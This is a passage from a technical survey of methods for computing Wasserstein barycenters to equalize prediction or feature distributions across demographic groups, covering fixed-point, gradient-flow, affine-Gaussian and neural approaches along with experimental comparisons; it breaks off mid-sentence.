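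On photographs of hand gestures, even $t=2$ was too slow, so the search was limited to averages of points near the solution for $t=1$. This lowered the cost by a further 2.8% to 5.4%, but it took hours to compute barycenters of just three images, and the shortcut has no guarantee. All these tests were in two or five dimensions, so they provide little evidence about 20 or more dimensions.

A college that wants to offer only ten combinations of fee and scholarship can also choose them from the averages of $t$ sample points. This restriction raises the lowest possible cost by at most the same factor, $1+1/t$, but finding the best ten still requires integer programming, which can be slow.

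### Moving the points

Free-support methods start with $n$ points of equal mass and move them. Pedro Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues analysed the basic iteration in 2016, and Cuturi and Doucet had earlier proposed a similar update for samples. Each round has two steps:

1. Solve a transport problem from the current points to each group, and let $T_s(z_i)$ be the average destination of point $z_i$ in group $s$.
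2. Replace $z_i$ with $\sum_s p_s T_s(z_i)$.

The transport cost never rises from one round to the next, because the weighted average is the best place for each point when the couplings are fixed, and solving the transport problems again cannot increase the cost. One round takes time of the order of $kn^3\log n$ with an exact solver. In a test with recordings of brain activity from 90 people, each described by points in 512 dimensions, 50 rounds took about 214 seconds.

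However, the iteration can stop far from the barycenter. In the earlier feature-repair example, two equally large groups each occupy two opposite corners of a rectangle, one at (0, 0) and (1, 2) and the other at (0, 2) and (1, 0). The barycenter is at (½, 0) and (½, 2), with a transport cost of 0.25. If the iteration starts at (0, 1) and (1, 1), transport matches these points to both groups by the first coordinate. The average destinations are the starting points themselves, so the iteration stays there, with a transport cost of 1. Stretching the second coordinate can make the ratio between the two costs arbitrarily large.

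A good starting point prevents such failures. If everyone adopts group $r$'s distribution, the cost is $\sum_s p_sW_2^2(\mu_s,\mu_r)$. Averaging this over the groups, with weights $p_r$, gives

$$\sum_{r,s}p_r\,p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_r,\mu_s)=2\sum_{r<s}p_r\,p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_r,\mu_s).$$

The sum on the right, without the factor of 2, is the earlier lower bound on the cost of parity. At least one group's distribution therefore has a cost of at most twice the minimum. If the iteration starts from the points of the group with the lowest cost, this guarantee still holds, because no round increases the cost. In the rectangle example, starting from either group reaches the barycenter in one round.

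Johannes von Lindheim analysed two methods in 2023 that need even less computation, each amounting to a single round. The first starts from one reference group and averages each member's partners across all groups. It requires solving $k-1$ transport problems, and the resulting barycenter objective is at most $1/p_r$ times the minimum, where $p_r$ is the reference group's share. The second uses every group as the reference in turn and pools the results. It requires solving $k(k-1)/2$ transport problems and guarantees an objective at most twice the minimum.

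### Gradient flows

The fixed-point iteration requires the whole sample in every round. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* avoids this by moving the points that approximate the barycenter in small steps, each based on small random batches. The points start as random draws from a normal distribution. In each step, the algorithm draws $m$ people from every group, solves an entropic transport problem from the points to each batch, and moves every point a short way towards the weighted average of its destinations. Extra terms in the objective can keep classes apart or add noise.

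With $L$ rounds of rescaling per transport problem, each step takes time on the order of $kLmn$, which grows only linearly with the number of points. In tests on synthetic data, the method was 2 to 50 times as fast as the full-sample algorithm. It also handled 65,536 points, while the full-sample algorithm ran out of memory above 16,384.

Small batches introduce their own bias. If a batch has only one person per group, every point moves towards the same place in each step, so the points gather around the overall mean. Larger batches reduce this effect but take longer.

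The paper proves that the cost approaches the minimum exponentially fast, apart from a sampling error proportional to $\sqrt{n(d+1)/m}$. The theorem assumes that the gradient is small only when the cost is close to its minimum. This holds for some families of distributions, such as normal distributions with suitably bounded covariance matrices, but it fails in the rectangle example, where the gradient is zero at a cost four times the minimum. The sampling error is also too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With 1,024 points in 20 dimensions and batches of 1,024 people, it exceeds the largest cost the data could produce, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from the paper's experiments.

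### Reducing the number of coordinates

Extra coordinates slow transport algorithms down mainly by making distances slower to compute. With images this can take most of the time. Izzo and colleagues showed that one can compute the barycenter after a random projection to far fewer dimensions:

1. Multiply every point by a random matrix with $m$ rows.
2. Compute a barycenter of the projected points with any method, and record how much of each person's mass goes to each barycenter point.
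3. Return to the original coordinates, and place each barycenter point at the weighted average of the people assigned to it.

If the barycenter may have at most $n$ points, it is enough to project to a dimension $m$ of the order of $\log(n)/\epsilon^2$, which depends on neither the original dimension nor the number of groups. With high probability, the projection preserves the cost of every such solution within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$. A solution whose cost is within a factor $c$ of the best in the projected space is therefore within a factor $c(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ of the best in the original space.

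Izzo and colleagues projected 698 face images from 4,096 dimensions to 30, and 10,000 handwritten digits from 784 to 30. The objective value rose by about 5% in both cases. A single squared distance typically changes by about a quarter under such a projection, but these errors largely cancel when the distances are summed. The running time fell to 9% of the original for the faces, but only to 73% for the digits.

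The maps that move each group onto the target are safer to compute from the original distances than from projected points. Izzo and colleagues constructed pairs of point sets for which the matching found after projecting to fewer than about $\log n$ dimensions is far from optimal in the original space.

Slicing reduces the problem further, to one dimension. The squared sliced Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average, over all directions, of the squared distance between their projections onto a line, which can be computed by sorting. To find a sliced barycenter, an algorithm picks random directions, sorts the barycenter's current points and each group's samples along each direction, and moves every barycenter point along that direction towards the weighted average of the group samples at its rank. This takes about $kn\log n$ operations per direction, plus the projections.

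Two distributions are the same if their projections onto every direction match, so slicing can detect differences that correcting each coordinate misses. But the sliced distance differs from the Wasserstein distance. For the earlier pair of standard bell curves with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the squared sliced distance is about 0.37, while the squared Wasserstein distance is 1.6. A target with a small sliced distance to the groups may therefore still add a lot of prediction error, and the analyst should compute the actual increase before using it.

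### Correcting model outputs and reaching new people

Li and colleagues combined these ideas into a complete correction for vector predictions. They solve a transport problem between every pair of groups and replace each person's prediction with the weighted average of their partners' predictions. They pool the results to get von Lindheim's second target, then transport each group onto it, solving one more transport problem per group. Four groups require ten problems in total. A partial correction mixes the base and fair predictions, as in one dimension.

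These steps give corrections only for people in the sample. For a new person with base prediction $y$ in group $s$, Li and colleagues take a weighted average of the corrected predictions of similar people in that group:

$$\hat g(y,s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,T_s(y_{s,i})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-y_{s,i}\|^2}{h^2}\right).$$

In this kernel regression, $y_{s,i}$ is the base prediction of person $i$ in the sample, and the bandwidth $h$ determines how far away a person can be and still count.

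The averaging can break parity even if the target and the maps are exact. In the six-person salary example, both groups' corrected salaries are 35, 50 and 65. With $h=10$, a new member of group 1 with a base prediction of 50 gets 60.6 instead of 65, because the member with a base prediction of 40 also has a large weight. A new member of group 2 with a base prediction of 80 gets 64.7, because that group's base predictions are further apart. An employer with a cut-off of 62 would accept the new member of group 2 but not the new member of group 1, although both rank highest in their groups.

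The problem is smaller if we average the changes to the neighbours' predictions, instead of the corrected predictions themselves, and add that average to the new person's base prediction. The two people then get 63.5 and 65.1. A smaller bandwidth also helps in this example, but in a noisy sample it makes each correction depend on one or two people.

Li and colleagues' bound on the remaining disparity reflects both problems. One term vanishes as the bandwidth $h$ approaches zero. The other is proportional to $1/h^4$ times the squared distance between the sample and the population, so halving $h$ multiplies it by 16. The proof relies on a duality for the order-1 distance, so as written it does not establish the bound for order 2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the method converges as the sample grows.

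They tested it on four data sets:

| Data | Outputs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, celebrity photographs | 10 attributes, or a vector of 128 numbers | 4, by gender and age |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 5 diseases | 4, by gender and age |
| Customer, marketing data | Customer categories | 4, by gender and marital status |
| UTKFace, photographs of faces | A vector of 512 numbers | 5, by race |

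Computing transport between large samples was so slow that the experiments used only 5% of the training images from CelebA and CheXpert, about 8,100 and 11,200 images respectively. They compared the method with six others, including one that corrects each output separately and one that trains a network so that a second network cannot guess the group.

On the attributes and diseases, joint correction beat separate correction and also had lower disparity than the other methods at the same accuracy. Its loss of accuracy on the X-rays was negligible. Methods that retrain all or part of the model also reached low disparity but lost much more accuracy.

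The 128-number and 512-number vectors are the hardest test. In plots of these vectors, the groups remained clearly separate when Li and colleagues corrected each coordinate separately, but mixed when they corrected the coordinates jointly. Joint correction also gave a better balance between parity and accuracy when they used the vectors for other predictions. These results are good evidence for correcting vectors jointly, but they don't show how close the target was to the true barycenter.

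### Repairing data with a gradient flow

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* tests two versions of its algorithm on data repair. One moves each group's features to their barycenter, and the other moves features and outcomes together. The paper compares them with four neural-network solvers. The table gives accuracy followed by the disparate impact ratio, whose target is 1.

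| Data and attribute | No repair | Features only | Features and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.808, 1.96 | 0.792, 1.01 | 0.793, 0.99 |
| Adult, race | 0.808, 0.61 | 0.799, 0.99 | 0.833, 0.98 |
| Adult, both | 0.808, 2.13 | 0.792, 1.03 | 0.848, 0.91 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.674, 1.97 | 0.659, 1.02 | 0.666, 1.05 |
| Credit, gender | 0.812, 0.92 | 0.802, 1.04 | 0.813, 1.09 |
| Law students, gender | 0.631, 0.94 | 0.627, 1.00 | 0.618, 1.02 |

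Repairing the features alone brought the ratio within 5% of the target every time and reduced accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Repairing outcomes as well was less consistent, and on the credit data it left the ratio slightly further from 1 than no repair did.

On the Adult dataset, the joint repair raised accuracy by up to four points over the unrepaired model. Removing group differences rarely raises accuracy that much. The gain may have come from the repair changing the outcomes used to measure accuracy. A map that takes the outcome as an input also can't repair the features of new people, whose outcomes are unknown.

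The paper concludes that joint repair performs best on average, based on its mean rank of 3.14 among six methods across accuracy and disparity. This is weak evidence, since the average rank of six methods is always 3.5 and the tests used only three random seeds. Combining the two measures also hides that feature repair had the best average rank for disparity, at 1.7, but the worst for accuracy, at 5.6.

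Data on crime in American communities allow a rough comparison between repairing the features and correcting the predictions. Feature repair removed the gap in average predictions but raised the mean squared error by 0.019, from 0.018 to 0.037. Chzhen and colleagues' correction of a random forest's predictions raised it by only 0.013, though it left a little disparity. The smaller increase fits the theory, but the models and data splits differ.

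### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the number of groups and coordinates, and on whether the distances between two groups fit in memory. These distances take up 0.8 gigabytes for two groups of 10,000 people and 80 gigabytes for two groups of 100,000.

| Problem | Method |
|---|---|
| Two groups that fit in memory | Ordinary transport, which is exact in any dimension |
| Several groups, two or three coordinates | The exact geometric algorithm for small samples, a grid with Bregman projections for large ones |
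| Several groups, many coordinates, up to about 10,000 people per group | Transport between all pairs, then the fixed-point iteration from the cheapest group |
| Larger groups, many coordinates | A gradient flow with batches as large as possible |
| Thousands of coordinates | Random projection to find the target, then one of the methods above |

Consider the 32 groups defined by five yes-or-no attributes, with 312 people in each group and 20 coordinates per person. The exact linear program is far too large to solve. Using the sample points as candidates for the barycenter's support gives a linear program with about 100 million variables, which is solvable but slow. Computing transport between all pairs of groups requires solving problems with fewer than 100,000 variables each, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The pairwise results also give the lower bound on the cost.

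With so few people in 20 dimensions, computing the barycenter a few per cent more accurately is rarely worthwhile because of sampling error. Collecting more data from the smallest groups or correcting fewer coordinates is likely to help more.

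## Gaussian and affine approximations

When the data have few people and many coordinates, an analyst can describe each group by its mean and covariance matrix instead of by its points. The covariance matrix contains the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. With 20 coordinates, the mean and covariance matrix come to 230 numbers per group, however many people it contains. If each group's predictions follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, these numbers determine the barycenter exactly, and a computer can find it in a fraction of a second even for 32 groups.

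Sampling error also shrinks faster. Halving the error in an estimated mean or covariance takes about four times as many people, compared with about 1,000 times as many under the general bound for samples in 20 dimensions.

### The barycenter of Gaussians

The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the squared distance between their means, plus the squared Wasserstein distance between the distributions after centring both at zero. The mean of the barycenter is therefore the weighted average of the groups' means, and the remaining problem is to find the barycenter's shape.

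*A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015) gives a short argument that the barycenter of Gaussian distributions is also Gaussian. The objective value of a joint matching depends only on the means and covariances of the matched points' coordinates. Some jointly Gaussian matching has the same means and covariances as the best matching, so it is also optimal. The barycenter is the distribution of the matched points' weighted mean, which is Gaussian because the points are jointly Gaussian.

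Let $\Sigma_s$ be the covariance matrix of group $s$, and let $S^{1/2}$ be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is $S$. If every $\Sigma_s$ is invertible, the barycenter's covariance matrix is the only positive definite solution of

$$S=\sum_s p_s\left(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s\,S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

In one dimension, this says that the barycenter's standard deviation is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations, as in the earlier examples. In higher dimensions, $S$ appears on both sides and the equation generally has no closed-form solution for more than two groups. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues solve it by starting with any positive definite matrix $S$ and repeatedly replacing it with

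$$S^{-1/2}\left(\sum_s p_s\left(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s\,S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)^{2}S^{-1/2}.$$

This is the free-support iteration from the previous section. For Gaussians, unlike for point samples, it always converges to the barycenter if at least one group's covariance matrix is invertible.

The transport map from group $s$ to the barycenter is then affine, which means that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

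$$T_s(x)=\bar m+A_s(x-m_s),\qquad A_s=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,S\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}.$$

Here $m_s$ is the group's mean and $\bar m$ is the weighted average of the means. The formula applies to new people as well as to the sample, so the correction does not need the kernel regression that Li and colleagues used.

Each round of the iteration computes about one matrix square root per group. The square root of a $d\times d$ matrix takes time of order $d^3$, so a round with $k$ groups takes time of order $kd^3$. In a special low-rank setting, *Bures-Wasserstein Barycenters and Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2022) reduces the time per step to order $ndr$, where $n$ is the number of input matrices and $r$ is the rank of the current matrix.

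### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same mean, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each group. Both covariance matrices are then diagonal, so we can average each coordinate separately.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | diag(1, 4) | diag(9, 16) | diag(4, 9) |
| Standard deviations | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Factors that stretch the coordinates | 2 and 1.5 | 0.67 and 0.75 | |

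If the common mean is (0, 0), a member of group 1 at (1, 2) and a member of group 2 at (3, 4) both move to (2, 3). All three points are one standard deviation above the mean in each coordinate.

The squared distance between the groups is $(1-3)^2+(2-4)^2=8$, so parity adds ½ × ½ × 8 = 2 to the mean squared error. The same figure can be computed from the variances. The total variance is 5 in group 1 and 25 in group 2, an average of 15, and the barycenter's total variance is 13, which is 2 less. Xu and Strohmer use a general identity of this kind, in which the drop in the data's variance when every group moves to the barycenter equals the mean squared error that parity adds.

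When coordinates are correlated, the maps also mix them. In the earlier pair of standard bell curves with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the barycenter has no correlation and a variance of 0.8 in each coordinate. The map for the first group shrinks distances by a third along one diagonal and doubles them along the other, so it moves a member at (1, 1) to (0.67, 0.67) and a member at (1, −1) to (2, −2).

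Xu and Strohmer's algorithm uses a simpler update, which replaces $S$ with the right-hand side of the covariance equation. In the diagonal example, Álvarez-Esteban's iteration starts from the identity matrix and reaches the answer, diag(4, 9), in one round. From the same start, the simpler update gives diag(2, 3) after one round and is within about 0.2% of the answer after ten. Both have the same fixed point, but Álvarez-Esteban's convergence proof does not cover the simpler update, which makes it the riskier choice.

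### Convergence guarantees

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues saw fast convergence in simulations but did not prove a rate. Chewi, Maunu and colleagues (2020) proved the first rate in *Gradient descent algorithms for Bures-Wasserstein barycenters* by treating the iteration as gradient descent with a full step. If every covariance matrix has eigenvalues of at most 1 and a determinant of at least $\zeta$, each iteration multiplies the gap between the objective and its minimum by at most $1-\zeta^2/4$.

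The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it can shrink exponentially with the dimension. In 20 dimensions, with eigenvalues between ½ and 1, it can be as small as about one millionth. The theorem then guarantees a tenfold reduction in the excess cost only after about 10 trillion rounds.

Altschuler, Chewi and colleagues (2021), in *Averaging on the Bures–Wasserstein manifold*, removed the dependence on dimension. Their bound uses the condition number $\kappa$, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest across all groups. With a step of $1/(2\kappa)$ instead of a full step, the excess cost after $T$ rounds is at most

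$$\exp\left(-\frac{3T}{64\,\kappa^{5/2}}\right)$$

times its starting value. In the example with eigenvalues between ½ and 1, a tenfold reduction takes at most about 280 rounds, whatever the dimension.

The bound is still loose when some directions vary much more than others. For $\kappa=1{,}000$ it allows more than a billion rounds per tenfold reduction. But in tests on 50 covariance matrices of this kind in 50 dimensions, the full step needed no tuning and always did at least as well as ordinary gradient descent on the matrix entries. A general-purpose solver took about 15 seconds, orders of magnitude longer.

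In practice, a singular covariance matrix is a more common problem than slow convergence. It occurs when one feature is an exact combination of others, or when a group has fewer people than coordinates, and it means that $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ does not exist. The analyst can drop redundant features or add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma_s$.

### The pseudo-barycenter

Real predictions are rarely Gaussian, but Xu and Strohmer apply the same affine maps and call the result a pseudo-barycenter. Every group then has the same mean and covariance matrix, but the groups' distributions may still differ in shape.

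They proved that no predictor with the same mean and covariance matrix in every group has a lower mean squared error, provided the base predictor is the conditional mean. The result is the true barycenter if the groups are Gaussian or, more generally, if they belong to one location-scatter family. Such a family consists of the distributions that positive definite affine maps can produce from a single starting distribution, which can have any shape, for example independent uniform coordinates.

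The proof also gives the added error. It equals the cost of parity for Gaussian groups with the same means and covariance matrices:

$$\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2\big(N(m_s,\Sigma_s),\,N(\bar m,S)\big).$$

The pseudo-barycenter is at least as accurate as the barycenter because it only has to equalize means and covariances across groups, which any predictor that satisfies parity also does. The theorem does not bound the disparity that remains.

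The formula also gives a quick lower bound on the cost of parity for any number of groups. In the earlier hexagon example, this bound is 0.50, which is closer to the exact cost of 0.56 than the bound based on pairs of groups. But it is zero whenever the groups differ only in shape, and the pairwise bound can then be larger, so it makes sense to compute both and use the larger.

### Repairing features and outcomes

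Affine maps also let Xu and Strohmer correct the data before anyone trains a model. Their method has three steps:

1. Map each group's features to their pseudo-barycenter.
2. Within each group, estimate the covariance matrix of the best linear prediction of the outcome from the repaired features. Find the affine maps that would bring these predictions to their own pseudo-barycenter, and apply the maps to the outcomes themselves.
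3. Train any model that estimates a conditional mean on the repaired features and outcomes, without the sensitive attribute.

The second step corrects the predictions in advance by stretching the outcomes before the model is trained. This works because predicting the stretched outcomes gives the same result as stretching the predictions. For example, suppose a repaired feature has a standard deviation of 1 in two equally large groups, and each unit of it raises the outcome by 2 in one group and by 4 in the other. The predictions have standard deviations of 2 and 4, so the target standard deviation is 3. After the first group's outcomes are stretched by 1.5 and the second's by 0.75, each unit raises the outcome by 3 in both groups, and a model trained on the pooled data learns this common slope.

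Xu and Strohmer state that the repaired data are optimal when the features and outcomes are jointly Gaussian in each group. This fails if a feature has opposite effects in two groups. Suppose each unit of the feature raises the outcome by 2 in one group and lowers it by 2 in the other. The linear predictions already have the same distribution in both groups, so the method changes nothing. A model trained on the pooled data then shows no relation between the feature and the outcome. Reversing the feature's sign in one group would have preserved parity and all the information. The proof is wrong here because it treats predictions with the same distribution as identical for each person. Before pooling the data, an analyst should check that the main features have similar effects in every group.

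After an affine map, a yes-or-no feature can still reveal a person's group. Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of an equally large group answer yes. The affine maps turn no and yes into 0.09 and 1.13 in the first group, and into −0.08 and 0.88 in the second. The groups now have the same mean and variance, but each value occurs in only one group and so identifies it. Xu and Strohmer therefore offer an optional step that randomly rounds the values to 0 or 1, with a higher chance of 1 for higher values. If the analyst scales the values by a range common to both groups, about 40% of each group ends up with a yes. Scaling by each group's own range would restore the original answers.

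When a data owner does not know which column other people will want to predict, Xu and Strohmer suggest treating all columns as features and repairing them jointly. This protects more information but loses more accuracy.

### Experiments

Xu and Strohmer tested classification on the Adult and COMPAS data, with gender and race as the sensitive attributes. They used logistic regression and random forests to compare their repair with two earlier pre-processing methods, one by Calmon and colleagues and the other by Zemel and colleagues. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and disparity by how far the ratio of the groups' positive rates was from 1.

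The affine repair reduced this disparity to nearly zero on both data sets and kept AUC fairly high. It beat Calmon's method on both measures. Zemel's method came close to the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity, but the analyst could not choose the balance between them in advance. Deleting the sensitive attribute removed much of the disparity on Adult but little on COMPAS.

For regression, Xu and Strohmer compared the affine methods with Chzhen's correction by rank on the data on law students and on crime in American communities, with race as the sensitive attribute. The differences were small. The affine methods did slightly better with linear regression on the law students and with a neural network on the crime data, and slightly worse in the other two cases. They suggest that matching whole distributions may overfit the training sample.

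The table shows the total running time in seconds, including training.

| Data and model | Chzhen's correction | Affine repair |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, linear regression | 78.2 | 3.7 |
| Crime, neural network | 84.9 | 10.3 |
| Law students, linear regression | 6,380.6 | 0.8 |
| Law students, neural network | 6,457.1 | 106.6 |

These times exaggerate the advantage for single-number predictions. The correction by rank took more than three seconds for each of the 2,046 law students in the test set. Looking up a rank in sorted predictions is almost instant, so the delay must come from the software rather than the method.

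The affine repair took longer on the crime data than on the law-school data, even though the crime data cover only 1,994 communities. The crime data have 97 features and the law-school data have 9, and the method's running time depends more on the number of features than on the number of records.

In another test, Xu and Strohmer predicted 11 numbers for each community, including house values, rents and crime, from 87 features. Deleting the sensitive attribute removed almost none of the disparity. Repairing the data worked about as well as applying affine maps to the model's predictions. They did not compare either method with an exact barycenter, although they could have computed one with ordinary optimal transport for two groups of this size. All their tests had two groups, so they don't show how well the affine approximation works for many groups, where exact methods fail and it would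 be most useful.

### When equal means and covariances are not enough

Suppose half of one group has predicted salaries very close to 40 thousand and the other half very close to 60 thousand. The other group's predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 thousand and a standard deviation of 10 thousand. Both groups have the same mean and variance, so the affine correction leaves the predictions unchanged. An employer with a cut-off of 55 thousand would still accept 50% of the first group and 31% of the second. If the groups are equally large, exact parity would add about 10 to the mean squared error (with salaries in thousands), but the Gaussian formula gives an increase of zero.

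With several features, the difference can be harder to see. Suppose everyone answers three yes-or-no questions. Members of group 1 always give an odd number of yes answers, members of group 2 always give an even number, and the possible patterns of answers are equally common within each group. Half of each group then answers yes to any one question, and the answers to any two questions are independent. The two groups therefore have the same means, covariances and joint distributions of pairs of answers, but counting the yes answers identifies everyone's group.

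A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a decision tree can. If group 1 earns more, a tree trained on the repaired features and the original salaries will reproduce the whole salary gap. Repairing the salaries as well removes the gap in the averages, but anyone who receives the features can still infer each person's group.

Xu and Strohmer argue that equal means and covariances are enough to hide the group from methods that use nothing else, and they give k-means and principal component analysis as examples. This is right for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, but k-means uses the positions of individual points. In the salary example, k-means would place two centres at 40 and 60 in the first group and at about 42 and 58 in the second.

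An analyst can detect such differences by training two classifiers to guess the group from the repaired features, one linear and one flexible, such as a random forest. Both need testing on people who were not in the training data. If the forest beats chance but the linear classifier does not, the groups still differ in shape. Skewed incomes, separate clusters and yes-or-no features are warning signs even before this test.

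If the final output is a single number, an analyst who is allowed to use group membership can fix the problem by correcting the model's predictions by rank. For vectors, the maps themselves have to be nonlinear. Xu and Strohmer recommend affine maps for tabular data, where simplicity and robustness matter more, and more complicated maps for images. *Provably convergent stochastic fixed-point algorithm for free-support Wasserstein barycenter* (2025) offers one nonlinear alternative, a fixed-point method that provably converges for continuous distributions, which need not belong to any parametric family.

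## Neural-network methods for barycenters

A neural network can learn nonlinear maps, which the affine approximation cannot represent. Training uses small random batches from each group, so it doesn't need a grid of candidate points or a table of all the distances between people. The trained network applies directly to new people, whereas the sample-based methods need an extra step such as kernel regression. The main drawbacks are that training may not find the barycenter and that errors in the learned maps can leave some disparity.

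### The dual problem

Most of these methods use the dual of the barycenter problem, which looks for a system of subsidies instead of a common distribution. Suppose a member of group $s$ who moves from $x$ to $y$ pays the squared distance and receives a subsidy $v_s(y)$, which may be negative. If everyone chooses the cheapest destination, the net cost for someone at $x$ is

$$u_s(x)=\min_y\left[\|x-y\|^2-v_s(y)\right].$$

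The functions $u_s$ and $v_s$ are called potentials. The subsidies must balance at every destination, so that $\sum_s p_s v_s(y)=0$. The dual problem is to find the balanced subsidies that make the average net cost as high as possible:

$$\max_{\sum_s p_s v_s=0}\ \sum_s p_s\,\mathbb{E}\,u_s(X_s),$$

where $X_s$ is a random member of group $s$.

This value is never above the cost of parity. If every group moved to the barycenter, the subsidies would cancel and the average net cost would equal the cost of parity. Letting each person choose the destination with the lowest net cost cannot raise that average. With the best subsidies, the two values are equal and the chosen destinations form the barycenter.

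For example, suppose two groups of equal size have normal distributions with means of 40 and 60 and the same standard deviation. The best subsidy is $20(y-50)$ for the first group and $-20(y-50)$ for the second. Members of the first group then do best by moving up 10, and those of the second by moving down 10. The average net cost is 100, which equals the cost of parity.

Suppose a larger share of group 1 than of group 2 chooses destinations near some point. Lowering group 1's subsidy there and raising group 2's then increases the value. The subsidies are therefore optimal only when all groups have the same distribution of destinations. If training stops early, their distributions may still differ.

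### Learning maps and potentials together

The most direct approach is neural optimal transport, which Kolesov, Mokrov and colleagues (2024) applied to this problem in *Estimating Barycenters of Distributions with Neural Optimal Transport*. A network $T_s$ for each group predicts the cheapest destination, and a second network represents the subsidy:

$$\max_{v}\ \min_{T}\ \sum_s p_s\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|X_s-T_s(X_s)\|^2-v_s(T_s(X_s))\right].$$

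Training alternates between changing the maps to lower this value and changing the potentials to raise it. Subtracting the weighted average of all the potentials from each one keeps their weighted average at zero. If the groups' distributions have densities, the maps in the exact solution are the true transport maps.

In practice, the two sets of networks may not converge, because each keeps adjusting to changes in the other. If the maps are not fully optimized for the current potentials, they don't send people to their lowest-cost destinations, so the computed value is too high and may exceed the cost of parity. An analyst therefore can't use it as a lower bound.

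### Convex networks

Two earlier methods use the fact that a transport map is the gradient of a convex function. If the potentials are written as $u_s(x)=\|x\|^2-2\varphi_s(x)$ and $v_s(y)=\|y\|^2-2\bar\varphi_s(y)$, then both $\varphi_s$ and $\bar\varphi_s$ can be chosen to be convex at the optimum. The gradient of $\varphi_s$ maps group $s$ to the barycenter, and the gradient of $\bar\varphi_s$ maps the barycenter back to group $s$.

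An input-convex neural network can represent only convex functions. Each layer computes

$$z_{l+1}=\sigma(W_l z_l+A_l x+b_l),$$

where the entries of $W_l$ are non-negative and the function $\sigma$ is convex and non-decreasing. Both conditions preserve convexity from one layer to the next. Such networks can approximate any convex function on a bounded region.

Fan, Taghvaei and Chen (2020), in *Scalable Computations of Wasserstein Barycenter via Input Convex Neural Networks*, add a generator $h$, a network that turns random noise $Z$ into points of the barycenter. Their loss has three levels:

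$$\min_h\max_{f}\min_{g}\ \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|h(Z)\|^2+\sum_s p_s\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_s(\nabla g_s(X_s))-\langle X_s,\nabla g_s(X_s)\rangle-f_s(h(Z))\right].$$

Here $f_s$ corresponds to $\bar\varphi_s$ and $g_s$ to $\varphi_s$. When they are optimal, the expression equals, up to a constant, half the weighted sum of squared distances from the generator's distribution to the groups' distributions.

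Fan and colleagues proved that the true barycenter solves the ideal version of this problem if the groups have densities. They did not prove that training finds it, because the outer problem is not convex. Merging the two minimisations into one step made training unstable, so the algorithm needs three nested loops. Accuracy also depended on the choice of $\sigma$.

Korotin, Solomon and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Wasserstein-2 Barycenter Estimation without Minimax Optimization*, avoid the nested loops by minimising a single loss:

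$$\sum_s p_s\mathbb{E}\,\varphi_s(X_s)+a\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s p_s\bar\varphi_s(Y)-\tfrac12\|Y\|^2\Big]_+ +b\sum_s p_s\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla\bar\varphi_s(\nabla\varphi_s(X_s))-X_s\right\|^2.$$

The first term is the dual objective with its sign reversed. The second penalises subsidies that add up to less than zero. The third, called cycle consistency, penalises maps that do not return people to their starting points.

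They proved that if the loss is $\Delta$ above its minimum, each group's corrected distribution is within a squared distance of order $\Delta/p_s$ of the barycenter, where $p_s$ is the group's share of the population. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups. For a minority of 5%, the bound is 19 times as large as for the other 95%.

The theorem also requires strong enough penalties and points $Y$ that cover every region where the barycenter has mass. Since the barycenter is unknown, the algorithm draws $Y$ from a mixture of an initial guess and its current estimates. Fan and colleagues object that the penalties can make the problem non-convex even for quadratic potentials, which a convex network would otherwise handle well.

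### Learned fixed-point iteration

Korotin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Iterative Networks for Barycenter Estimation*, argue that convex networks are too limited for large problems such as images. Their method is a neural version of the fixed-point iteration, and it allows networks of any design. It repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the generator as $G_0$. For each group, train a map $T_s$ from the generated points $Y=G_0(Z)$ to the group, using the loss
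$$\max_v\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|Y-T_s(Y)\|^2-v_s(T_s(Y))\right]+\mathbb{E}\,v_s(X_s).$$
2. Retrain the generator to produce the weighted average of the destinations, by minimising $\mathbb{E}\|G(Z)-\sum_s p_sT_s(G_0(Z))\|^2$.

Like the version for sample points, it can stop at a distribution that is not the barycenter.

Another drawback for fairness is that the method learns maps from the barycenter to the groups. A correction needs the reverse maps, which the analyst has to train afterwards. On small colour images, the main training took two to three days on four graphics processors.

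### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns simple noise into data and has a computable density. In 2025, Gabriele Visentin and Patrick Cheridito proposed using one flow for all groups. Given noise $z$ and a group $s$, the flow returns a point $G_s(z)$. The points it returns for the same noise form a tuple with one point from each group, as in the exact linear program, and the tuple's weighted mean is a barycenter point.

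The loss combines two aims, with a constant $c$ to set the balance:

$$-\sum_s \mathbb{E}\log q_s(X_s)+c\,\mathbb{E}\sum_s p_s\Big\|G_s(Z)-\sum_{s'}p_{s'}G_{s'}(Z)\Big\|^2,$$

where $q_s$ is the flow's density for group $s$. The first term makes the flow fit each group's data, and the second keeps the members of each tuple close together. The correction for a new person is then

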